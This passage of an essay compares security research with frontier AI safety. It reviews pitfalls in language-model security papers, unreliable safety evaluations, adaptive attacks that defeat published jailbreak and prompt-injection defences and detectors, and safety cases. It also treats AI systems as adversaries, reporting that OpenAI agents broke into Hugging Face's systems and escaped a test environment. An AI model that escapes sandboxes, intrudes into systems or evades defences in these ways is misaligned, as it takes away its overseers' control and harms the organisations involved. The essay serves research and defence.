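| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected, of 72 | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on material from the internet without checking whether somebody planted harmful examples | At least 20 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels data or judges answers, and nobody checks it | 15 | 9 |
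| Data leakage | The model has already seen test material, or information it wouldn't have in practice | 47 | 10 |
| Model collapse | A model trains on the output of language models, which can make it worse and less varied | At least 10 | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is longer than the model can read, so part of it is missing | 24 | 10 |
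| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use one fixed or vague prompt, although wording can change the result | 23 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers test some models and claim the result for others | 34 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | Readers can't tell exactly which model the researchers used | 62 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them. Some of the counts are less reliable than others. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the reviewers averaged 0.55 before discussion, but only 0.28 for data leakage and 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy, the most common pitfalls after model ambiguity. In 27 of the 47 leakage cases, the reviewers had no direct evidence and inferred leakage, for example because the test data had been public before the model's training ended.

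### How much the pitfalls can change a result

To measure the effect of model ambiguity, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper had named its model only as GPT-4, so they tried three OpenAI models from that family. The models caught 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. (The third, GPT-4.1, came out after the original paper, so a careful reader would not have chosen it.)

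They also reran the secret-keeping test from *Whispers in the Machine*, with a secret in the system prompt and 1,000 attempts spread over 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the secret in 4.6% of attempts and the next version in 16.1%. If a paper reported a leak rate for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" without naming the version, the figure could be off by a factor of more than three for another version.

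Downloadable models also vary in their quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The researchers tested quantized copies from two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model and supplier | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
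| Code Llama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues suggest that strong compression makes models more vulnerable. That fits Code Llama and Llama 3.1, but the Ollama copy of Llama 2 leaked least at 2 bits. The supplier could matter as much as the number of bits, since the two 4-bit copies of Code Llama leaked in 15.5% and 58.2% of attempts. It is safer to conclude that the effect is large and hard to predict, so papers should report the exact copy they tested.

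To measure the effect of data leakage, the researchers trained a small model to find vulnerable code in three standard datasets, then trained further copies with part of the test set mixed into the training data. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of vulnerabilities a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, more than many published improvements, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

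They then looked for leakage in seven existing models, four of them commercial. They asked each model to complete 100 descriptions of code changes from one of the datasets and 100 functions, given the first half of each. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. The researchers consider leakage unlikely here, although a model might benefit from having seen a function even if it cannot reproduce it. The result also calls for caution about the 27 "likely" cases, because this dataset draws on well-known public code and would have looked like a probable leak.

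To assess context truncation, the team measured the length of vulnerable functions. About half exceed 512 tokens, yet eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model limited to that length. In a real flaw in the PostgreSQL database, the faulty line begins at token 692, so truncation would remove it from such a model's input.

The experiment on model collapse is the least informative about published work. A small model was trained on 50,000 samples of Python code, and each later model was trained only on its predecessor's output, for ten generations. The original model assigned steadily lower probability to the output of each generation. But the reviewers counted this pitfall whenever any machine-written text had influenced a model's weights, and one round of training on such text is much milder than ten.

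### What a count of pitfalls proves

None of these experiments reran any of the 72 studies in full, so they show how far a pitfall can distort a result but not how often it did. Model ambiguity counted as fully present if a study omitted even one detail, such as the quantization level, but such a study may still be right. Arp and colleagues made the same point about the 30 papers they reviewed, all of which they called excellent contributions.

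Reviewers also judge mostly from the text, so a team that checked its labels but didn't mention it looks the same as one that never checked. The earlier review, by Arp and colleagues, gave authors the benefit of the doubt, whereas the newer one, by Evertz and colleagues, includes likely cases in its totals. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the authors they reviewed. On average, the 49 of 135 who replied agreed with the findings 63% of the time and thought their own papers had 2.77 pitfalls. Evertz and colleagues report no such survey, and they publish their ratings without naming the papers, which protects the authors but prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent, with the share of papers that have data leakage given as 65% in one place and 57% in another.

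### What happened to the attacker

The nine newer pitfalls include no counterpart to "inappropriate threat model". Data poisoning involves an attacker, but he tampers with the researchers' training data and need not be the attacker their paper is about. A study can therefore avoid all nine and still have no plausible attacker. Suppose a team uses full access to an open model to optimise a gibberish suffix, reports the exact version, checks every label by hand and claims nothing about other models. The reviewers would find none of the nine pitfalls, even if nobody had a reason to attack that model in that way. The Saarbrücken team that planted instructions for Bing Chat described specific attackers and tested a real product, but the reviewers would probably mark the study down for model ambiguity because the owner could change that product at any time.

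Most of the evidence suggests that this is a difference of scope rather than a retreat from realistic attackers to tidy experiments. Evertz and colleagues say they want to complement the older lists with problems that language models create or make worse, and implausible attackers are an old problem. Eight of the ten pitfalls in the 2020 list already concerned the validity of experiments. Nearly half of the newly reviewed papers use language models as tools, so their main question is whether the tool works. Several of the same researchers have continued to specify attackers in other studies, including the one on agents that leak secrets.

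The reviewers' criteria for prompt sensitivity and model ambiguity also partly cover deployment. They marked a paper for prompt sensitivity if it tested a model's resistance to attacks with only a generic instruction such as "You are a helpful AI assistant", which few real products would use. For model ambiguity, they checked whether the researchers had used the web page or the programming interface, because the filters and hidden instructions may differ.

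The older review found an inappropriate threat model in more than half of its papers, but the newer one gives no comparable figure for the 38 papers on the security and safety of language models. Those papers can measure a jailbreak's success rate without distinguishing a novelist from a criminal, so a tenth item about the attacker would have been useful in the newer review.

### Success rates that depend on the setup

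Machine-learning researchers have found similar faults in their own tests of language models. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Mila in Montreal examined such a test from the list of harmful requests to the final verdict on each answer.

The lists usually contain only 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the true success rate could plausibly be between 42% and 58%. Beyer and colleagues applied this reasoning to the claim in an OpenAI study that the company's o1 model was better than existing models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts from a published chart and compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good,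 and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists harmful requests, with a model as judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Resists harmful requests, with people as judges | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Answers harmless requests | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The public tests alone don't support the claim. Beyer and colleagues accept the study's conclusion because of larger internal tests that OpenAI had also run. The first two rows are more worrying, because the automatic judge was harsher on the competitor's model than on OpenAI's own.

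Language models used as judges also disagree with one another. The Munich team gave two popular judges more than five million answers from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 25 percentage points across attacks and up to 24 across models. The study didn't compare the judges' verdicts with human ones, so it doesn't show which judge was more accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise concludes that such judges don't measure robustness reliably. Errors matter most for attacks that try many prompts and stop at the first success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of being counted as successful even if every answer is harmless.

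Small choices in the attack code also change the results. GCG, the best-known method for optimising suffixes, succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, depending on details that most readers would skip, and on 47% when the researchers left out the system prompt. Against Llama 2, it succeeded on 91% of requests with correct code and 63% with code that ignored an invisible space at the start of each reply.

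One of these details is another case of the inverse feature-mapping problem. GCG edits tokens, and some token sequences cannot be produced by any text a person could type. For example, the tokenizer may merge two neighbouring tokens when it reads the text. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack code lets some of these impossible inputs through, and they ask researchers to store every attack as a string that a user could enter. The principle is right, but the error was small in their test, where the stricter filter lowered the success rate only from 78% to 77%.

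They also credit the norm with making image attacks and defences comparable, and note that language-model research has no agreed substitute. They want researchers both to compare attacks at equal cost or equal success and to build datasets that resemble real threats and conversations.

The paper includes the case against its own proposals. Short lists of requests save compute, which matters when a single attack can take hundreds of thousands of model runs per request, and 50 requests were enough to show that attacks fitted to a model can succeed almost every time. That is a fair defence of small tests when the effect is huge, but not when two models differ by only a few points.

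### Benchmarks that wear out

Even a careful test loses value if models train on it. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, reports on a November 2025 Dagstuhl seminar where a working group of seven people from universities and companies discussed benchmarks. The report is not fully independent of the Munich paper, because Günnemann co-wrote both, though he was not in this working group.

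The group described a loop in which researchers set up a test, attack it, defend against the attack, and start again. Many attacks and defences fit one static environment so closely that they soon lose their relevance. Data from the environment then ends up in the training data of new models, and companies have an incentive to let that happen. A new model may therefore resist the published attacks only because it has seen them, much like the updated ChatGPT in the study by Shen and colleagues. The group also described a larger loop, in which researchers discover that the test itself had little to do with real systems. It cited *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and the practitioner survey by Grosse, who was one of the group's members.

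It mainly recommends defences that are secure by design, stronger adaptive attacks, and realistic environments that change over time. Benchmarks would keep a fixed framework but replace the concrete content, so that training on old versions helps less. It also recommends testing both whole applications and isolated weaknesses, since a single injection often causes a failure. In an informal check, the group found that many items in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together. If 150 requests behave like 30 independent ones, the plausible range in the Munich example widens from 42–58% to about 32–68%.

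These are the opinions of a small group after a few days of discussion, and the report contains no figures for overfitting. Some of the proposals also conflict. Defences are hard to compare when each has faced a different adaptive attack, a problem RobustBench avoids by using a fixed test. If the test content changes every few months, it is hard to tell whether a better score means a better model or an easier test.

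The group disagrees with some security critics about the role of economic arguments. It wants researchers to measure how much money and time an attack takes and how visible it is, and it accepts that hiding a change matters only in some settings, such as invisible text in a document. But it warns against using economic arguments to restrict what a benchmark may include, since a real attacker may have a far larger budget than the test allows. A benchmark that reports the money, time and visibility involved in each successful attack would let a bank and a hobby website draw different conclusions from the same results.

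## What frontier AI safety shares with security research

Companies that build the most capable models also have to decide how much money, time and skill an attacker should need to break their defences. This is part of frontier AI safety, which deals with severe harms from such models, through misuse or through the models' own behaviour. Like security researchers, people in this field design attacks against specific defences, name the attackers they worry about, put safeguards around the model, and write out arguments that a system is safe. The two fields may share a habit because one learned it from the other or because both ran into the same problem. Citations, shared authors and researchers' own explanations of what they borrowed give some evidence of which happened.

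### Robustness on the safety agenda

Adversarial robustness was on the safety agenda before chatbots became popular. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, listed it among the problems to solve in order to limit long-term risks and rare but extreme ones. Its first examples of the problem were attackers deceiving an intrusion detector and a malware scanner.

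"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" accepted much of the security critique. It noted that most research dealt with norm-bounded changes, and it cited Pierazzi and colleagues on malware and Gilmer and colleagues on copyright filters. Simplified problems help to drive progress, it argued, but researchers should avoid focusing too heavily on any one of them. It recommended work on attackers who can only query a system, on vehicles that compare several cameras, and on defences that change while in use. It also continued to support the norm-bounded tradition, calling for better adversarial training and mathematical proofs of robustness.

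German security groups play little part in this. The list of 210 references contains nothing by Rieck, Holz or Schönherr, and Pierazzi's team worked in London. Much of the German research in the list comes from machine-learning groups in Tübingen, where Matthias Hein helped create RobustBench.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Sommer and Paxson's paper on intrusion detection, but only as an example of using machine learning to find intruders. Sommer and Paxson had also warned that false alarms wear out analysts. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same warning about monitoring AI systems, but support it with a review of alarms on hospital equipment. They seem to have drawn this conclusion from medical research rather than from the security paper they cite.

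### Attacks designed against the defence

The adaptive attack is the clearest case of borrowing from security research. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Researchers in this area usually test a defence against a fixed list of known prompts or a standard attack that they don't adapt to the defence.

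In each of the team's attacks, the attacker proposes some prompts, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model writes the prompts and learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model alters the best prompts so far. A third uses gradients, and in the fourth, people write the prompts in an online contest with over 500 participants. The team chose whichever method seemed most likely to break each defence.

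| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions tell the model what to trust or what to refuse | 3 | Above 95% |
| Developers train the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector screens the text | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| A hidden check tests whether the text has diverted the model | 2 | 95% against one, every case against the other |

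One of the training-based defences let through 2% of the attacks on a fixed list but 96% of the adaptive ones. The figures aren't a ranking of the defences, because the team tested each one on roughly the benchmark its developers had used.

MELON is one of the two defences with a hidden check. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instructions must have come from the material. An attacker who knew nothing about the check succeeded 76% of the time, while one who knew how MELON works reached 95% by adding a line that tells any system doing a summary to ignore the rest. Keeping the design secret would have stopped about a fifth of the attacks.

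Nasr and colleagues take their standard from computer security and cryptography, where, they write, citing Kerckhoffs, a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers can't reliably beat it. They also explain why machine-learning researchers stopped relying on human attackers. Against image classifiers, a short program such as PGD finds better attacks than any person could. Against language models, the programs are weaker and slower. GCG, for example, needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a 20-token suffix. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario. Hundreds of people had more chances than one program, so the comparison is weak evidence about skill, but a defender does face all of them at once.

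People as well as papers spread this practice. David Wagner of Berkeley, who had helped Carlini break the image defences of 2018, co-wrote two of the 12 defences. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote one of those defences and the paper that broke it. The practice therefore passed from security to the laboratories largely through researchers at Berkeley and, in Florian Tramèr's case, Zurich.

German work is a documented source for the threat, but not for the method. Nasr and colleagues cite the Saarbrücken study by Greshake and colleagues for prompt injection. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), a position paper from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, Rando, Zhang and colleagues credit prompt injection to Riley Goodside and Simon Willison, who described it in 2022, and cite Greshake and colleagues for manually written attacks. The two credits are compatible because the Saarbrücken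 team contributed the indirect form of prompt injection.

Security conferences don't always enforce the standard that Nasr and colleagues attribute to the field. A leading one accepted the SABRE defense although its developers had run no adaptive attack. Carlini points out that they had also reported about 93% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. A reviewer who knew the norm-bounded literature would have seen that this accuracy was impossible.

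Nasr and colleagues test whether a defence can be broken but leave out how hard it is to break, which other security researchers care about. They assume a large budget and argue that a defence provides no real security if it falls to a day's computing on a cluster of graphics chips. That standard is reasonable for jailbreaks, because people share them. It is less helpful to a small firm that wonders whether anyone would spend a day's computing on attacking its mail assistant.

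### Thresholds for kinds of attackers

Frontier laboratories publish policies that set out which capabilities would call for which precautions. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic's first policy dates from September of that year.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Each specifies the people a model would help.

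| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programmes |
| What the model lets them do | Make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them | Develop new weapons without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists |
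| Whom the safeguards should stop | Individual users and fairly small teams | Even well-funded and well-staffed attackers |

This is close to the concrete attacker that Gilmer and colleagues asked for, with a purpose, skills and a budget. It also supplies what a jailbreak's success rate leaves out, the difference that the answer makes to the person who gets it. For CB-2, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best models of 2023. The policy contains no formula, but for an attacker $a$ the comparison amounts to

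$$U_a = P(\text{success} \mid a, \text{ new model}) - P(\text{success} \mid a, \text{ 2023 models}).$$

The same jailbroken answer can have a large $U_a$ for a chemistry student and almost none for a team that already employs specialists.

Deciding which attacker to defend against is difficult even for a company that has thought about it for years. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold to better match the threat it had in mind. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' documents, reports that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification. The new test appears harder to meet, since a model could speed up such a team considerably without replacing the specialist it lacks.

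The thresholds have mixed origins. The part about stealing a model plainly comes from computer security. For CB-2, Anthropic thinks companies would probably need protection roughly in line with SL4, a level on the RAND research institute's scale, which ranks defences by the strongest attacker they should keep out. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO", an extreme version of an old security concern. The idea of tying precautions to capabilities has a separate history, if METR's account is right. The footnotes to the weapons thresholds define terms and cite no research on evasion, so there is no sign that the German groups or Gilmer's team influenced them.

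The two fields also choose attackers for different reasons. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attackers who already exist and found that they rely on guessing. Anthropic wants to prevent the first catastrophe, so it has to plan for attackers who may never have succeeded. Past incidents would be little help in identifying them, and nobody can check from experience whether a team with a few million dollars is the right one to plan for.

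### Filters and restrictions

Specifying which attackers to defend against can change what a company builds. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop input and output classifiers, models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Its standard at the time concerned attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise. The current protections also include exemptions for vetted users, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and monitoring of attackers' behavior. A test of the whole deployed system would have to cover all of these.

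The four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are simpler versions of such a filter. Three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth is a commercial product from Google. The automated attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence. In the contest, people produced 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting. Many look like ordinary office messages, such as a notice that company policy requires staff to log a rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. A detector that blocked such notices would also block genuine ones. The detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

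The result doesn't carry over directly to the much more elaborate classifiers of the large laboratories. The tests also let the attacker keep trying, whereas a company can close the account of a user who repeatedly triggers its filters. Anthropic's policy treats quick detection of misuse as a possible substitute for blocking it. A fair test of that approach would measure how often attackers succeed before the company notices them, which testing the detector alone can't show.

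Companies respond to the weakness of single filters by adding more layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues had drawn safety research as slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. That picture comes from the study of accidents, and it works best when the layers fail independently. If three filters each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But an attacker who can adapt looks for a text that all three miss, and if such texts are easy to find, the second and third filters add little. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks beat the model and its detectors even when they combined several detectors.

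Restricting what an agent may do can stop an attack that no filter recognises. An agent without internet access, for example, can't send a stolen file to a server. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes that limit what they may do, and has its strongest models try to break out. Limiting a program's privileges is one of the oldest ideas in computer security, but OpenAI attributes the changes to its own experience in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Such limits are a bigger drawback once the product is in use, because customers want an assistant that can read their mail and act on it.

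Rando and colleagues agree that elaborate safeguards have protected users from harmful content, but they object that outsiders can't test these safeguards rigorously because companies keep many of the details secret. The critics' demand to test deployed systems therefore conflicts with the companies' interest in hiding how they work. MELON suggests that the secrecy provides some protection, though less than a company might hope.

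### Written arguments for safety

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that carrying it out fully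 would greatly improve on current practice.

OpenAI acknowledges that this practice came from safety engineering. Its guidelines mostly concern the models' own behaviour. Anthropic's policy is closer to security research because it requires published reports explaining how a model's capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that certain attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for CB-1 but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

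For CB-1, an argument of this kind might go as follows.

1. Left unguarded, the model could help a small team with basic technical training to make a known chemical weapon.
2. The filters and the model's refusals withhold the answers that such a team would need.
3. The company notices people who keep trying, and closes their accounts before they succeed.
4. The team can't steal the model and run it without the filters.

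Each step needs a different kind of evidence, and all of them depend on who the attacker is. Step 2 is the weakest. An engineer's measurement of how metal wears under a given load will still hold next year, but a jailbreaker can read about a filter and change his method. Nasr and colleagues say that testing can at best fail to break a defence, not prove it robust, so the strength of step 2 depends on how skilled the testers were. If the company had tested the filter on a list of old prompts, the argument would look complete but prove very little.

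### Whether realistic problems are easier to solve

The critics hoped that studying real attackers would lead to defences that work outside the laboratory. Language models have pushed much of the field towards studying such attackers, but the 12 broken defences are a discouraging early result. Rando and colleagues think the field is now worse off than when it studied small changes to pictures, because its problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

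- *Defining.* Image attacks need a limit so that the original label stays correct, but a model should never give bomb-making instructions, whatever the request, so a jailbreak has no natural limit. But some inputs should clearly not count, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text that the user has just typed.
- *Solving.* "Harmful" is not a quantity that a program can maximise. Attack programs instead maximise something related, such as the chance that the reply begins by agreeing to help. Defenders can't prove that a model resists every attack when nobody can say what the attacks are.
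- *Evaluating.* The language models that judge answers are unreliable, and attackers can fool them too. Unannounced changes to products also make results hard to repeat.

The paper reviews six areas of research and finds most of these difficulties in nearly all of them. It also considers the reply a security researcher would make, that the small-perturbation problem was always a stand-in and the field may look stuck only because it has finally taken on the real problem. Rando and colleagues answer that both kinds of work are legitimate if researchers say which they are doing. Showing that a product is vulnerable is useful when the harm is clear, even if nobody can measure it exactly. For scientific understanding they prefer narrow, formal problems, and they argue that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vague ones.

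That last step is open to doubt, because a formal problem can be harder than a real one. The defender of a real system may be able to change things that the formal problem holds fixed. After a decade of work, nobody has built a network that resists every small perturbation, but Quiring and colleagues removed the cause of image-scaling attacks by changing how the software shrinks a picture. Similarly, taking away an agent's internet access stops some thefts without making the model more robust.

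These successes support the other half of the argument, since each concerned a problem that somebody could state exactly. Specifying a concrete attacker can define a problem as exactly as a norm can. When the attacker wants one particular file and can send one email, a researcher can check whether the file left the system, as Evertz and colleagues did with their secret string. Rando and colleagues grant that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that researchers can measure it directly, although their summary lists defining success as a difficulty for injections too. The problem remains hard because the attacker can write anything in the email and simulated offices differ from real ones.

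Naming the attacker helps less with jailbreaks. A laboratory can decide to defend against a small team with undergraduate training, but it still has to find out whether a given answer would help that team. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expert knowledge have trouble judging whether bomb-making instructions would work.

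## Where the two diverge over AI systems as adversaries

Security research usually starts from a human attacker, as in jailbreaks and prompt injections. Frontier AI safety often does too, as in Anthropic's weapons thresholds, but part of the field also treats the AI system itself as a possible source of harm. Training might leave the system with a tendency to pursue its task by forbidden means, or to pursue something other than its task, and it could then do damage that nobody asked for.

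### A threat model without a person

Two of the three parts of a threat model, knowledge and capabilities, carry over easily to an AI agent. Its knowledge is the text and files it can read, and its capabilities are the actions its tools permit. A defender can list both, much as they would for a hacker who has taken over an employee's account.

An AI agent's goal is harder to specify than a human attacker's, which investigators usually infer from what the attacker stands to gain. An agent has no finances of its own, and its behaviour depends on how its developers trained it, so researchers have to measure how often it does something harmful under given conditions. Safety researchers call this tendency the agent's propensity.

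| | A person attacks through the model | The AI system causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | Money, politics, curiosity | Training, the assigned task, or text that the system reads |
| What may discourage the attack | Effort, expense, fear of arrest | Very little, so somebody has to block or stop the system |
| What the developer can change | The model's refusals and the software around it | Also the training that produced the behaviour |
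| Where it can happen | Mostly in products that people use | Also in the laboratory, during training and tests |

Security practitioners have long relied on making attacks not worth the effort. Human attackers get bored, but an AI agent continues for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

A defender who doesn't know an AI system's goal can assume the worst about it, just as Kerckhoffs' principle assumes the worst about what an attacker knows. The defender then asks whether the safeguards would hold if the system were trying to get past them. Those safeguards may be far stricter than a harmless system needs, which is the same drawback Huang and colleagues saw in assuming an all-knowing attacker.

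### The agenda at Dagstuhl

The Dagstuhl seminar of November 2025 is a good record of what security researchers thought important a few months before AI agents began breaking into companies. Forty people took part, eight from institutions in Germany, including Rieck, Schönherr and Fritz. Günnemann and colleagues report that the organisers asked whether an adversary who interacts with a language model can make it behave incorrectly or can violate users' privacy, and what else the spread of these models might do to society. The participants formed six working groups.

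- *Certification* proposed a label that would tell buyers how well a system resists, for example, prompt injection.
- *Manipulation of humans* considered how language models could influence people on a large scale.
- *Privacy* traced how personal data can leak at each stage of a model's life, and how attackers could use a model to piece together facts about someone from public fragments.
- *Peer review*, which included Rieck and Pierazzi, concluded that nobody can reliably detect reviews written by a language model, and recommended clearer norms and better incentives instead.
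- *Attack surface*, which included Fritz, outlined a way to trace business risks back to weaknesses in a system.
- *Benchmarks* examined how researchers test safety and security.

The benchmark group defined safety as including alignment, which it explained as whether a model will refuse to produce hate speech or to explain or carry out dangerous practices. It defined security as whether somebody can hijack a model or application and make it do something destructive, such as leaking or deleting information. The group associated safety failures with jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, and security failures with indirect prompt injections.

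In both cases the harm typically starts with text that a person wrote to cause it. A system that does damage while working on a legitimate task is hard to classify. It could be called an alignment problem, since laboratories use "alignment" to mean whether a system acts as its developers intend. But a test of refusals wouldn't find the problem, because nobody made a request that the system should have refused.

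The attack-surface group described threat sources ranging from highly capable adversaries, such as nation states, to insiders and accidental actors, but did not name AI systems. An agent resembles an insider because it has legitimate access, and an accidental actor because it can do harm without malice. Unlike an accidental actor, though, an agent may keep looking for a way around access controls, so defences against accidents would be too weak. The usual measures against insiders rely on the fear of getting caught, which an agent may not have.

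The manipulation group, which included Schönherr and Laskov, came closest to treating AI as an actor. It discussed autonomous influence campaigns, in which a language model researches its targets and tailors messages to each one. The group noted that tiredness, empathy and guilt would not hold such a system back. But in its report, scammers and states run the harmful campaigns, so a person still chooses the goal.

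Even the meeting's talk closest to frontier safety dealt with a human attacker. Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania spoke on impossibility results in AI safety, and one of his two results concerned a person who hides a harmful project by splitting it into harmless-looking questions. However, one week of discussion doesn't define a field, and a meeting on security and privacy was likely to concentrate on attackers.

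### What German projects study

Publicly funded projects in Germany show a similar pattern. Rieck's group at TU Berlin takes part in all five projects, and the dates below come mostly from the university's project pages.

| Project | Dates | What it studies | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALFOY | 2023–2027 | How attackers could use machine learning | The attacker's tool |
| AIGENCY | 2023–2026 | Opportunities and risks of generative AI in computer security | A tool for attackers and defenders |
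| DISTEL | 2026–2029 | Whether a language model's security changes with the version, software or hardware | The thing under test |
| CYBERAIT | 2026–2028 | A national contest in finding software flaws with AI | The contestants' tool |
| AMIRA | 2027–2030 | How adversaries could falsify explanations of what a model does | The target |

MALFOY is a European Research Council grant. According to *Mehr Cybersicherheit gegen Angriffe mit künstlicher Intelligenz*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, its aim is to take the position of an adversary to find out how learning algorithms could discover security flaws, generate exploits and construct attacks. Rieck's group then wants to design defences that take attackers with such tools into account. An older version of the group's project list shows the grant running until 2028.

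AIGENCY is larger. Fraunhofer AISEC, an institute for applied security research, leads it, with CISPA, TU Berlin, FU Berlin and the company Aleph Alpha as partners. The research ministry provided five million euros over three years, according to BIFOLD's *Project Launch AIgenCY*. The project covers malware, fraud and disinformation, reconnaissance before an attack, explaining models' decisions, and watermarks that show where data came from. FU Berlin's *AIgenCY* gives 2027 as the end date and lists Fritz and Holz as the partners at CISPA.

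DISTEL addresses a question that the fingerprinting work raised. None of its stated aims concerns a model that acts against its operator, but a method for comparing versions could also detect when a new version breaks rules more often than the old one.

AMIRA comes closest to frontier safety. It deals with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. Many safety researchers hope these methods will reveal whether a model has hidden aims. AMIRA examines how an adversary could manipulate a model or its inputs so that the method produces a false explanation. If an adversary can do this, safety researchers will want to know whether training can also do it by accident.

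Some researchers work closer to the boundary than these projects do. Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, who helped create RobustBench, was in the Dagstuhl group on benchmarks for both safety and security. Holz, who helped introduce indirect prompt injection, is now a director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum. He helped develop the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

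### Planning for attackers nobody has seen

The security critique suggests an argument against spending much effort on AI systems as adversaries. The argument is a reconstruction from work by Gilmer, Apruzzese and others on image classifiers and phishing detectors, and is not their stated position.

1. A claim that something threatens a system needs a plausible attacker, with a goal, access and abilities.
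2. An attacker is plausible if people have observed similar attacks or can explain what he would gain.
3. No one has recorded an AI system attacking anybody on its own, and any account of its goal is a guess.
4. Defenders have limited money and staff, and ordinary attackers already get in.
5. So defenders should concentrate on ordinary attackers until there is evidence of the other kind.

Premise 4 is the point Konstantin Berlin of Sophos made about adversarial examples, and it is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is weaker, because security researchers regularly plan for attacks that nobody has seen. Gilmer and colleagues asked for a plausible attacker, which need not have been observed. According to MALFOY's description, security research has to anticipate new developments as early as possible. FU Berlin says of AIGENCY that the new threat scenarios are neither known nor quantified, and that assessing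 them is urgent for that reason. These projects extrapolate only the method of attack, since they can take for granted that criminals and intelligence agencies exist. Somebody who plans for an AI adversary has to extrapolate the attacker as well.

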